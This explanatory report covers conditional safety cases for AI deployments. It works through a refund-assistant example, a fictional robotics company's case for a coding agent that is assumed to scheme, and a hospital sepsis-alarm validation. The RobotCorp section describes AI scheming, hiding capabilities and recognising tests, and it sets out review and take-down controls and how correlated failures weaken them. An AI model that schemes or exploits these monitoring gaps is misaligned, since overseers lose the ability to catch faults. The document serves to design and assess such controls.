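# Conditional safety cases for AI deployments: what they can establish and what has to be measured

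## What a conditional safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Developers and operators usually write one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release an AI model. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A conditional safety case lists conditions that must remain true for its conclusion to hold. These conditions matter for AI systems because developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, and because its behaviour varies with the instructions, tools and users around it.

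Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and UK Defence Standard 00-56 contains an often-cited definition. Regulators in these industries had moved from prescribing designs to setting goals, and each operator had to show how it met them. The method is now used more widely than the evidence for it supports. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find no robust proof that it is effective as a form of regulation, and that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft warned.

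### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The top-level claim is the conclusion that the case argues for. It is most useful when it specifies a harm, a probability and a period. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a highly capable general-purpose model: the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties the claim to a limited "deployment window", with a threshold such as 0.1% for the probability of a catastrophe within it, and proposes that regulators reassess the system before anyone extends the window. The period that a claim covers is its claim window. A probability of harm means little without one, because even a small daily risk adds up if the system runs for long enough.

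Nobody can directly test a statement as broad as "this model does not help cyberattackers". A safety case therefore breaks its top-level claim into narrower and narrower sub-claims, until a test result or a record can support each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts with a broad claim about cyberattacks and works down to the claim that the model scored no better than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks in finding software flaws. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels. The evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and it may be a test report, a log, a proof, an inspection record or expert judgement.

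A case also relies on assumptions, which are statements about the system or its surroundings that the case does not itself prove. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and must prepare a new case once the system exceeds that allowance. To discharge an assumption, or any other claim, is to support it well enough that nobody has to take it on trust. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, uses the word only for mathematical proof, and treats data, engineering review and an authorised person's decision as weaker ways of satisfying a condition. The wider sense is more practical here because few of the conditions that matter for a deployed AI system can be proved mathematically.

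A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step of the argument, may be false. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for writing and reviewing safety cases, distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that contradicts a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that the evidence does not support the claim. In its example of an undercutting defeater, engineers validated a test oracle (the procedure that judges whether each test output is correct) against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed. This does not show that the oracle is wrong, but the earlier validation is not evidence that it judges outputs correctly under the changed requirements.

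Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to weigh evidence that brings such problems out. Let e be the evidence and c the claim. One compares the probability of seeing e if c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A test result has zero weight if a safe system and an unsafe one would produce it equally often, however impressive it looks. Bloomfield and Rushby use the formula to make reviewers ask what the evidence would have looked like if the claim were false. They do not usually recommend putting numbers into it.

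### The conditional form

Write H for the harm, T for the claim window and p for the claimed limit on its probability. A conditional safety case then has this form:

**If assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ and bridge conditions B₁, …, Bₘ all hold, then P(H during T) ≤ p.**

In one sense, every safety case is already conditional. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 makes explicit assumptions part of the definition, and *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how, at each step of reasoning, the higher claim holds if the sub-claims and related assumptions hold. A conditional safety case also states the conditions in its conclusion, so a manager who reads only the conclusion will still see them.

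A bridge condition is a statement that must be true for a piece of evidence to support a claim about the deployment. The term is specific to this report; engineers use "side-claim" or "warrant", the latter from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. For example, "The test cases resemble real use" is a bridge condition because it describes how evidence relates to the world outside the test, whereas "The assistant has no internet access" is an assumption because it describes the system.

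Side-claims are most common in a step that engineers call substitution, where a claim about one thing stands in for a claim about another. Goemans and colleagues give a typical example: the model fails a suite of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities, so it is poor at finding them. This inference is invalid because a model could fail every task and still do well on real software, if the tasks were unusually hard or of the wrong kind. Goemans and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the tasks and evaluation conditions are representative of real-world scenarios. The conclusion then follows, and critics can see which claim to dispute.

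One bridge condition is rarely enough. The standard argument that a model is incapable of something, as Clymer and colleagues set it out, also requires that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, for instance by training it on examples of the task, and that the model stays incapable as it learns or as developers modify it during the window. Splitting a broad claim into parts, called decomposition, needs its own support. A developer who argues that a system is safe because each of six known hazards is under control also needs to state that there are no other hazards and that the combined risk from the six is acceptable.

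Conditions that hold at launch can fail a month later. Telemetry is data recorded from the system in operation and used to check whether the case still holds. Revalidation means repeating the tests behind a case after the model, its tools, its permissions or its setting has changed. Evidence gathered before a change may not apply after it. In an example from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), an AI agent checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft but doesn't justify any claim about the new one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers justify how long a case stays valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

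All of this is easier in a narrow deployment, where an AI system does a bounded task with known users, permissions and surroundings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses such a deployment as a trial, a coding agent at a fictional robotics company. A safety case for a chatbot open to anyone has to include assumptions about people and purposes that no one can list.

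### Deduction, inspection and measurement

There are three ways to support a statement in a safety case, and they fail in different ways.

**Deduction** derives the statement from others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate sensitive data. If the premise is true and the network is the only way out, the conclusion needs no experiment. Software can also carry out the deduction. In a wing-spar design that Tan used as a case study, an AI system wrote a program for the geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks before it entered the analysis. A sound checker of this kind accepts only designs that meet the formal specification, whatever produced them. The specification may still fail to capture what the engineers needed, and Tan notes that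 approving a specification does not prove it faithful.

**Inspection of a mechanism** means examining how a system works to confirm that it can or cannot do something. For example, an engineer reads the firewall rules and finds no open route, or reads the payment code and finds a hard limit. The result covers every input, including ones that no tester thought of, but it holds only if the inspector saw the whole mechanism and nobody has changed it since. Inspection works best on the ordinary software around a model. It is much harder inside a large neural network. Lee and colleagues note that the workings of these networks are hard to trace component by component, which older safety cases relied on doing.

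**Measurement** means running the system many times and counting the outcomes. It requires no understanding of the mechanism, which is why so much of the evidence about AI models takes this form. The result holds only for the cases the testers sampled and the version they ran. Tan states that a statistical guarantee applies only to a declared population and a fixed version of the model, and that it requires monitoring for a shift in that population.

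A real case mixes the three. For example, the statement that a system has no network access may rest on inspection, and the belief that inspectors rarely miss an open port may rest on measurement.

### What a valid argument does with doubt

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. Validity leaves open whether the premises are true. A short calculation shows what this means for the conditional form. Write C for "all the listed conditions hold". The total probability of harm is

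P(H) = P(H | C) × P(C) + P(H | not C) × P(not C).

If the case is sound, P(H | C) is at most p. About P(H | not C) the authors have made no claim, so it could be anything up to 1. Hence

P(H) ≤ p + P(not C),

and the probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each fails. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same rule for the steps inside a case: the doubt in a claim is no worse than the sum of the doubts in its sub-claims. They add that this is often very conservative. It is, because a failed condition does not always lead to harm.

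Suppose p is estimated at 0.1% in a safety case that relies on ten conditions, each of which a well-informed reviewer would believe with 99% confidence. The probability of harm is then at most 0.1% plus 10% (1% for each condition), or 10.1%. Better analysis might reduce p to 0.01%, but the total would only fall to 10.01%. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so adding up the 1% doubts only slightly overstates the chance that at least one condition fails. Confidence drops further in longer arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a chain of 15 to 25 claims, each held with "high" confidence, supports only "medium" confidence in the conclusion.

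A valid argument thus passes the uncertainty of its premises on to its conclusion without reducing it. Laying the argument out properly is still useful because it shows which premises are uncertain. Reducing that uncertainty requires new information about those premises, from an inspection or a measurement.

### A worked example: refunds up to $100

For example, an online shop might let an AI assistant handle refund requests. The assistant reads the customer's message and the order record, then either approves a refund of up to $100 or passes the request to staff. The shop's top-level claim is that in the 90 days after launch (T), the probability that wrongful refunds cost it more than $3,500 (H) is at most 0.1% (p). A wrongful refund is one the shop's written policy does not allow. The claim depends on three assumptions and two bridge conditions.

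| | Condition | Telemetry that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | The assistant can move money only through the payment service, which pays at most one refund per request and rejects any above $100 | The payment ledger, with the amount and order number of every refund and every rejected attempt |
| A₂ | The assistant receives at most 20,000 requests in the 90 days | A daily count of requests |
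| A₃ | The model, its instructions and its tools stay as they were in testing | A version number in every log entry and a record of every change to the configuration |
| B₁ | The test requests are independent random draws from the same mix of requests that customers will send | A weekly comparison of live requests with the test set, by product, reason, amount and customer history |
| B₂ | The staff who graded the test recognise a wrongful refund when they see one | A second team's blind review of a random sample of live decisions, and later signs such as returned parcels that never arrive |

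An engineer can check A₁ by reading the payment service's code and the assistant's permissions. If no refund exceeds $100, it follows that a loss above $3,500 takes at least 36 wrongful refunds. How often the assistant approves a wrongful refund has to be measured.

Say the shop runs the assistant on 3,000 test requests and the graders find no wrongful approval. Let q be the true rate of wrongful approvals per request. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. A high rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so one asks which rate would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

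(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. This is called the zero-failure rule, or rule of three. Using the exact formula, Tan calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to establish a rate of at most 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to bound the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that seeing no cases does not mean the drug is free of the effect.

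For the shop, 3,000 clean trials put the rate at 0.1% or less, with 95% confidence. Over 20,000 requests, that means at most 20 wrongful refunds on average. If the average is 20, the chance of 36 or more is about 0.08%, just inside the claimed 0.1%. The 0.08% accounts only for chance variation over the 90 days at a given rate, so it still depends on the 95% confidence in the test's bound on that rate.

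A single wrongful approval in the test would have raised the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and the claim would no longer follow. The shop also cannot repeat the test until it gets a clean run. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if testers ignore the failures along the way, so the evidence has to be N successive successes "and no other failures".

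The bridge conditions matter even more. If B₂ is only half true and the graders notice just half of the wrongful refunds, the same clean test bounds the rate at 6/n, or 0.2%. At that rate the shop should expect 40 wrongful refunds, and the probability of losing more than $3,500 is roughly three in four. The test report would look the same. For similar reasons, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study reports a count of zero, readers should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied and for how long.

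B₁ has a likely defeater too. If the shop took its test requests from last year's correspondence, the customers were writing to a human. Once people know that software decides, some will look for wording that gets a refund approved and share it. Wrongful refunds would then arrive in clusters, which violates the independence that the rule requires. The old requests would also be a poor guide to the new ones.

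Telemetry helps here, but slowly. If staff review 1,000 randomly chosen live requests a month and find nothing wrong, they need the whole 90 days to reach the bound that the shop claimed on the first day. A few hundred reviews can still reveal a large error early. If the true rate of wrongful refunds were 2%, a sample of 300 would contain six on average. Establishing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, and the same arithmetic limits what driverless taxi operators can prove from miles driven.

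### How published cases compare

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments, collected up to August 2025. They report that AI safety cases most commonly consist of conditional claims backed by empirical evidence, often because nobody can establish directly whether a system in real use is safe. This finding deserves some caution because it is more a reading of the literature as a whole than a count. Several of the 112 studies do not concern AI, and the review's table explicitly assigns 33 studies to plain assertions of safety and 26 to claims that hold only within stated operating limits. The categories overlap, and a third group, of claims that rest on restricted capabilities, is arguably conditional as well.

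Their criticisms bear directly on the conditions. Authors often argue that a new system is "no worse than" an existing one without saying whether anyone has shown the existing one to be safe. Many describe tests and audits without stating how independent, recent or complete they were, so a reviewer cannot judge the bridge conditions. At most 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions that follow from it, so most published cases resemble the refund table without its last column. Data from the field is somewhat less rare than that figure suggests, since the review lists 17 studies that use it as evidence. Fewer cases require somebody to reopen them after a named reading, such as a rise in wrongful refunds.

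## A coding agent at a robotics company

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues drew up a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people, for example in car factories and biology laboratories. In their scenario, the chief executive wants a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits software changes, to make development faster and cheaper. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, a model from Google DeepMind. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code that its own engineers write, so the new case has to cover only the risks the agent adds, which are its mistakes and the possibility that it schemes.

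Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developer or deployer intends. An ordinary bug is not scheming, however much damage it does. Braun, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer might argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming. They describe systems that hide their true capabilities as well as their objectives. This makes test results hard to use, because a harmless agent and a scheming one that recognises the test might both behave well. The RobotCorp team therefore assumed that the agent's goals were misaligned and asked whether the company could still keep it from doing unacceptable harm.

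Four people worked on the case for 12 weeks, playing both the engineers who write a safety case and the executive who has to rely on it. Nobody ran the agent or built a robot, so the case contains no test results from RobotCorp. It is useful for the structure of its argument and its list of the measurements that the argument would need.

### From the whole company to a funding decision

The team first planned to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use throughout RobotCorp. They hoped to build on Google DeepMind's published argument that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument did not carry over to RobotCorp because Google DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and had not defined severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adopted a threshold of $1 billion for financial loss, a hundred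 times what RobotCorp would tolerate. The argument also had unresolved defeaters.

The team then limited the agent to writing product code for the development department, which reduces the ways it could do harm. To cause harm, a bad change to a robot's software has to pass through one pipeline, where the company can check it, and then act through a machine that the company also designs. The limit also keeps the agent away from the safety engineers' tools. The team excluded that use because they were unsure what would happen if an agent helped build the systems that check its work.

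Even the narrower use needed controls that RobotCorp did not have. The team proposed new checks on code and new limits in the robots. Since none of these existed yet, there was no basis for a decision to deploy, and the team replaced it with a decision about funding. The head of product development now has to decide, at a project gate, whether to pay for the controls and for the evidence that they work. A decision about deployment would come at a later gate.

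This decision is much easier to support, because if it is wrong, RobotCorp wastes money and can stop the work, whereas a wrong decision to deploy could injure someone. The case now only has to establish that a deployment case could succeed if the controls perform as specified. Readers can easily miss this, because the top-level claim still describes an agent in use. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, a comparison the head of product development would presumably want before paying.

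### Dividing up one chance in 10,000

The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Read literally, this definition excludes an accident that injures one person without killing them. That seems inconsistent with RobotCorp's requirement that the risk of physical harm to its own employees and its customers' employees be very low.

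The team treated the 1 in 10,000 as a budget and divided it between causes.

| Cause of harm | Allowance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts with malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case, outside the project |
| The agent makes a mistake | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case, outside the project |
| The agent schemes | 1 in 40,000 | The RobotCorp case |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 | |

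Adding the allowances is a cautious way to combine them, just as adding is for doubts about separate conditions. But three quarters of the budget depends on two safety cases that the project did not include. Adding also works only if every harmful scenario belongs to some branch. The team's rule assigns a scenario with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause, but they had not yet tried the rule on mixed cases. When they compared their work with guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority on human insiders, they found mixed cases they had not considered, such as an agent that influences an employee or helps an outsider gain access. The people writing the scheming case and the people writing the misuse case could each leave such a scenario to the other group.

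The risk allowances do not add up one level down. The team split scheming into harm through product code and harm through RobotCorp's own systems, such as finance, and noted that it had not set the two shares. But the product-code claim of "less than 1 in 40,000" already uses the whole scheming allowance, and the claim for company systems is only that the risk is acceptable, with no figure. Unless that risk is zero, the total exceeds 1 in 10,000. The team could fix this by allowing, for example, 1 in 50,000 for product code and 1 in 200,000 for company systems, which add up to 1 in 40,000. This would make the product-code claim, which is already very demanding, harder to support.

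The 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation. A team member wrote up the decision-maker's understanding of the decision, and recorded that the decision-maker did not understand the derivation at all and that the decision depended on it.

The claim window is three months, but the team count harm over the lifetime of every product that contains the agent's code. A robot that ships in the second month might work for years before a rare combination of inputs triggers a fault. Telemetry from the three months can show what the agent submitted, what the checks stopped and how the new robots have behaved so far. It cannot show whether the claim was true, because RobotCorp would probably see three months without incident even if a dangerous defect were already in its products.

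A direct test is impractical in any case. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out a rate above 1 in 40,000 with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 windows (3 × 40,000) without a failure. One company with one agent would need 30,000 years. A thousand companies would need 30 years, and they would have to keep the same agent in the same setting throughout. Nobody could count a window as free of failure until every robot from it had been scrapped. The only practical way to support such a small number is to combine larger failure rates that can be measured.

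### Three legs under the product-code claim

The product-code claim has three supports, which the team call legs. The inability leg is that the agent cannot scheme well enough to sabotage the code. The physical leg is that the robot's design prevents harm even if the code is bad. The review leg is that checks stop bad code before anyone merges it into the product. Engineers call this layering defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI systems need it because no single safety technique is dependable enough.

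The inability leg comes from Google DeepMind's argument, and the team expect to delete it. They kept it in this version to add confidence, although they call it flawed elsewhere, and they point out the inconsistency themselves.

The **physical leg** covers mistakes as well as scheming, because a mechanical stop works the same way whatever the reason for a faulty command. Barrett and colleagues specify output limits that software cannot override, safety-critical settings that the agent has no permission to change, and a safety monitor that does not depend on the product code. An engineer could confirm much of this by inspection, and the result would hold for any program the agent might write. This makes it the most promising leg, but the team developed it least and listed no evidence for it, not even evidence still to be collected. It is also better at protecting people than at preventing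 financial losses. A robot that keeps shutting down safely hurts nobody, but hundreds of them could stop a car plant long enough to cost $10 million.

Most of the work went into the review leg. Google DeepMind had assumed that oversight which works for human employees works equally well for an AI. The RobotCorp team dropped this assumption because no measurement could provide evidence for or against it. They replaced it with a quantity, E, which is the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the checks stop before merging. Testers must assume that the agent codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the full review process, but cannot alter the checking systems or the records. False alarms must stay rare enough for developers to work with. Five controls contribute to E.

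| Control | Required property | Planned measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability gate | Every merged change answers an approved requirement or ticket | Share of code covered; how often the gate passes a change it should block |
| Automated checking | Tools detect faults by different methods and run where the agent cannot alter them | Whether the tools miss the same faults; repeated adversarial tests; records of where outside software came from |
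| Analysis of the agent's whole history | Changes pass inspection together as well as singly | Detection rate, false alarms and delay |
| Human review | Two people review each safety-relevant change, without first seeing the agent's explanation | A trial of reviewers with and without the explanation; whether they catch fewer faults as the workload grows |
| Take-down | After a confirmed detection, RobotCorp suspends the agent and withdraws its code until someone has rechecked it | A drill that records speed, completeness and false alarms |

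All the evidence for these controls is marked "to be gathered", as is all the evidence for the branch on company systems. In that branch the team require, among other things, that tests and descriptions written by the agent not count as evidence until somebody has independently confirmed them. The value of E is also undecided. At most, then, the argument shows that the agent would be safe enough if the controls met targets that nobody has set. The team do not expect even this draft to be logically valid. They checked an earlier version and concluded that the top-level claim would follow if all the assumptions, evidence and answers to defeaters were in place.

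E is a rate per harmful change, but the claim covers a three-month window. If the agent submitted ten harmful changes in that window, the chance that at least one got through could be almost ten times the chance for a single change. To set a target for E, the team would need to assume a number of attempts, and they have not stated one.

RobotCorp could use operating data to check more of this leg than of the top-level claim. Logs can show whether every merged change went through the gate and how long reviewers spent on it. The safety team can keep planting faults to see whether reviewers still find them. RobotCorp could also count how often a robot's physical limits stop a movement that the software commanded. A rising count would suggest, before anyone was hurt, that faulty code was getting past review.

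### When two layers miss the same thing

Suppose one harmful change reaches the checks during a window. Code review misses it with probability 1 in 200, and the physical limits fail to contain it with the same probability. (The figures are illustrative; the team set none.) If the two layers fail independently, the probability of harm is

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000,

which is exactly the scheming allowance. Both rates are large enough to test. By the zero-failure rule, about 600 trials without a miss would support each one, so 1,200 trials appear to do the work of 120,000. The saving comes entirely from the assumption of independence, and testing each layer alone gives no information about that.

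Reliability engineers describe the overlap with a beta factor, the fraction β of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls it the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. If each layer has a miss rate q, then to a close approximation

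P(both miss) = βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 1/200 and a tenth of the misses shared, this gives 0.0005 + 0.00002 = 0.00052, or about 1 in 1,900. That is 21 times the allowance, and the shared misses account for 96% of the total.

| Share of misses in common | Probability that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 13,400 |
| 5% | about 1 in 3,700 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,900 |
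| 50% | about 1 in 400 |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment, so RobotCorp would exceed its allowance even with good engineering. If the layers share a tenth of their misses, each can miss only about 1 in 4,000 for the total to return to 1 in 40,000. Even at 1 in 1,900, two overlapping layers let through only about a tenth of what a single layer would.

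The best defence is to make the layers work differently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, lists a shared sensor, power supply, software process and maintenance procedure among the common causes, and recommends barriers that use different technologies and signals. Code review and a mechanical stop meet this standard fairly well, but they could still share an error in the requirements. If RobotCorp's engineers underestimate how quickly a person can step into a robot's path, they will set the physical limit too high, and reviewers will approve code that matches the wrong figure. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the traceability gate cannot show whether a requirement is correct. They leave such errors to the requirements process and the physical layer, but the physical layer may contain the same error.

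Overlap is a greater worry among the tools and reviewers within the review leg. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write programs to the same specification without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs from five coding agents and 23 models, and also found substantial common failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that a company that lets similar models write, defend and test its software repeats the 1986 experiment under worse conditions.

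AI reviewers' errors overlap too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. IEC 61508 expects beta factors of roughly 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) puts the figure for models from seven vendors about ten times higher. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. These results come from benchmarks and panels of judges, so they do not give RobotCorp a value for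 β, but they are a good reason not to assume a small one.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that reviewers need an external specification as well as diversity, because different models can still all overlook something nobody specified. RobotCorp's traceability gate provides part of that specification, as long as the requirements are good.

RobotCorp can measure the overlap by collecting faults that one layer missed and presenting them to the other. If the layers were independent, the second would miss only about 1 in 200 of these faults, but if they shared a tenth of their misses, it would miss about 1 in 10. If the second layer caught all of 30 such faults, RobotCorp could rule out a miss rate above about 10%. Collecting 30 would take roughly 6,000 planted changes, since the first layer misses only 1 in 200. Confirming a rate as low as 1 in 200 would take 600 such faults,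 or 120,000 planted changes. RobotCorp could therefore plant enough changes to discover a serious overlap, but not enough to confirm the independence that the 1 in 40,000 figure requires.

It would also have to repeat the measurement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied established hazard-analysis methods to a coding agent at an AI laboratory and found that routine variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less independent.

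### When the model changes

The claim applies to an agent with a stated model version, scaffold (the software around the model that connects it to tasks and tools) and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent loses its merge rights. It can still propose changes, but nobody can merge them until RobotCorp has revalidated the new configuration. Barrett and colleagues compare this with what ISO 26262 and UL 4600, safety standards for road vehicles and autonomous products, require when a manufacturer modifies a system. Software can enforce and record this condition, so the safety case doesn't have to assume that the agent will stay the same for three months.

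To enforce it, RobotCorp has to know when the model has changed, and the supplier controls when that happens. On 18 September 2026 Google (2026) told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and has automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. If a three-month window had opened on the day of the September notice, RobotCorp would have lost the model more than two weeks before the window closed, while its own settings still named Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models don't last a whole window. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and was redirecting requests for it eight weeks later.

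The telemetry for this condition therefore has to record which model answered, because it may not be the one RobotCorp requested. If the supplier does not report the model reliably, RobotCorp could run a fixed set of tasks every day and look for a sudden change in the results.

One member of the team noted that the agent may become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers. The agent's configuration would stay the same, so the rule would not trigger revalidation, and RobotCorp would also need to retest on a schedule.

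Suspending the agent does nothing about code already in customers' robots. After a confirmed detection, the team would have RobotCorp audit every shipped version that contains the agent's work and recall products if the audit fails. The team was not sure this would work at scale, and judged that the question could wait until the deployment decision.

### The 18 defeaters

Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters and give each a status and a severity. Eleven concern the inability argument, four the controls, and three the structure of the case. Dropping the inability argument would therefore remove most of the list.

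Two of the four about controls have high severity. One is that the review leg's required properties are jointly sufficient only if they have no failure mode in common, which is the independence problem again. The other is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. The team address this in part by checking code before it is merged, so a slow review delays the developers but does not let unchecked code through. Analysis of the agent's history would still detect some problems only after merging, and the take-down procedure exists for those.

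Continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. The team say that neither more evidence nor better argument can resolve this defeater, which undermines their side-claim that they have identified all the remaining risks. Telemetry can reveal particular changes, such as reviewers approving code faster each month or finding fewer planted faults, but it cannot show that the list of possible changes is complete.

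The analysis of the agent's whole history raises a different difficulty because this control has no standard precedent. RobotCorp therefore cannot take its targets from established practice or defer to people with experience of it. Evidence would help here, but the company would have to work out from first principles how much is enough.

According to the paper, an open defeater shows where the case needs work and does not mean that the case will fail. This is fair at a funding gate. At the deployment gate, the defeater about employees' behaviour would still be open, and someone at RobotCorp would have to accept the risk in their own name or reduce it, perhaps by giving the agent to a few developers first.

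### Conditions of use from the supplier

RobotCorp has to do much of this work because it is buying a component without the usual safety documents. Under IEC 61508, a component's supplier provides a safety manual. ISO 26262 and the railway standard EN 50129 have similar arrangements for parts that a supplier develops without knowing the final product. These documents state the conditions under which the supplier's safety claim holds and what the buyer has to do to meet them.

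Barrett and colleagues propose that suppliers of AI models do the same. They ask for explicit conditions of use, an analysis of how the model fails and how often, and capability results that a customer can use to decide how strong an adversary its controls must withstand. The results would be valid only for an identified configuration. They argue that Google DeepMind's case currently depends on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get. A real inability argument would transfer to customers, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models, and they know of no supplier that has published an argument from alignment. Each customer therefore has to design its own controls and prove that they work.

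The most useful condition for RobotCorp might be a promise from the supplier to keep a named model version available for the whole claim window and to give notice before replacing it. Google gave 29 days' notice of the change to Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a third of RobotCorp's window. Published failure rates would help less directly because the supplier would have measured them on its own tasks. RobotCorp would need a bridge condition that its work on robot software resembles those tasks.

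A supplier of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use. The standards for out-of-context components deal with this by having the supplier state the use it assumed and the buyer check that its own use matches. For example, a model supplier might assume that a person reads every change the agent makes. RobotCorp would then have to show that its reviewers can keep up with the agent's changes.

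## A hospital sepsis alarm whose accuracy did not carry over

Hundreds of US hospitals have had to decide whether Epic Systems' test results for its sepsis alarm apply to their own use. Epic sells electronic health records, and the alarm, called the Epic Sepsis Model, is built into them. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a few hours' warning is valuable.

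This is a very narrow deployment. The alarm only alerts staff, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do about each alert. Version 1 of Epic's alarm, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, the software recalculated the score every 20 minutes and alerted staff when it reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

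### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic summarised the model's accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) notes that Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, without a single best estimate.

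In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared scores it had already produced with what happened to the patients. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%.

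Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model's AUROC was 0.63. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of other stays (its specificity). Of the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). These figures imply alerts on about 18% of all stays, with seven false alarms for every correct one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study.

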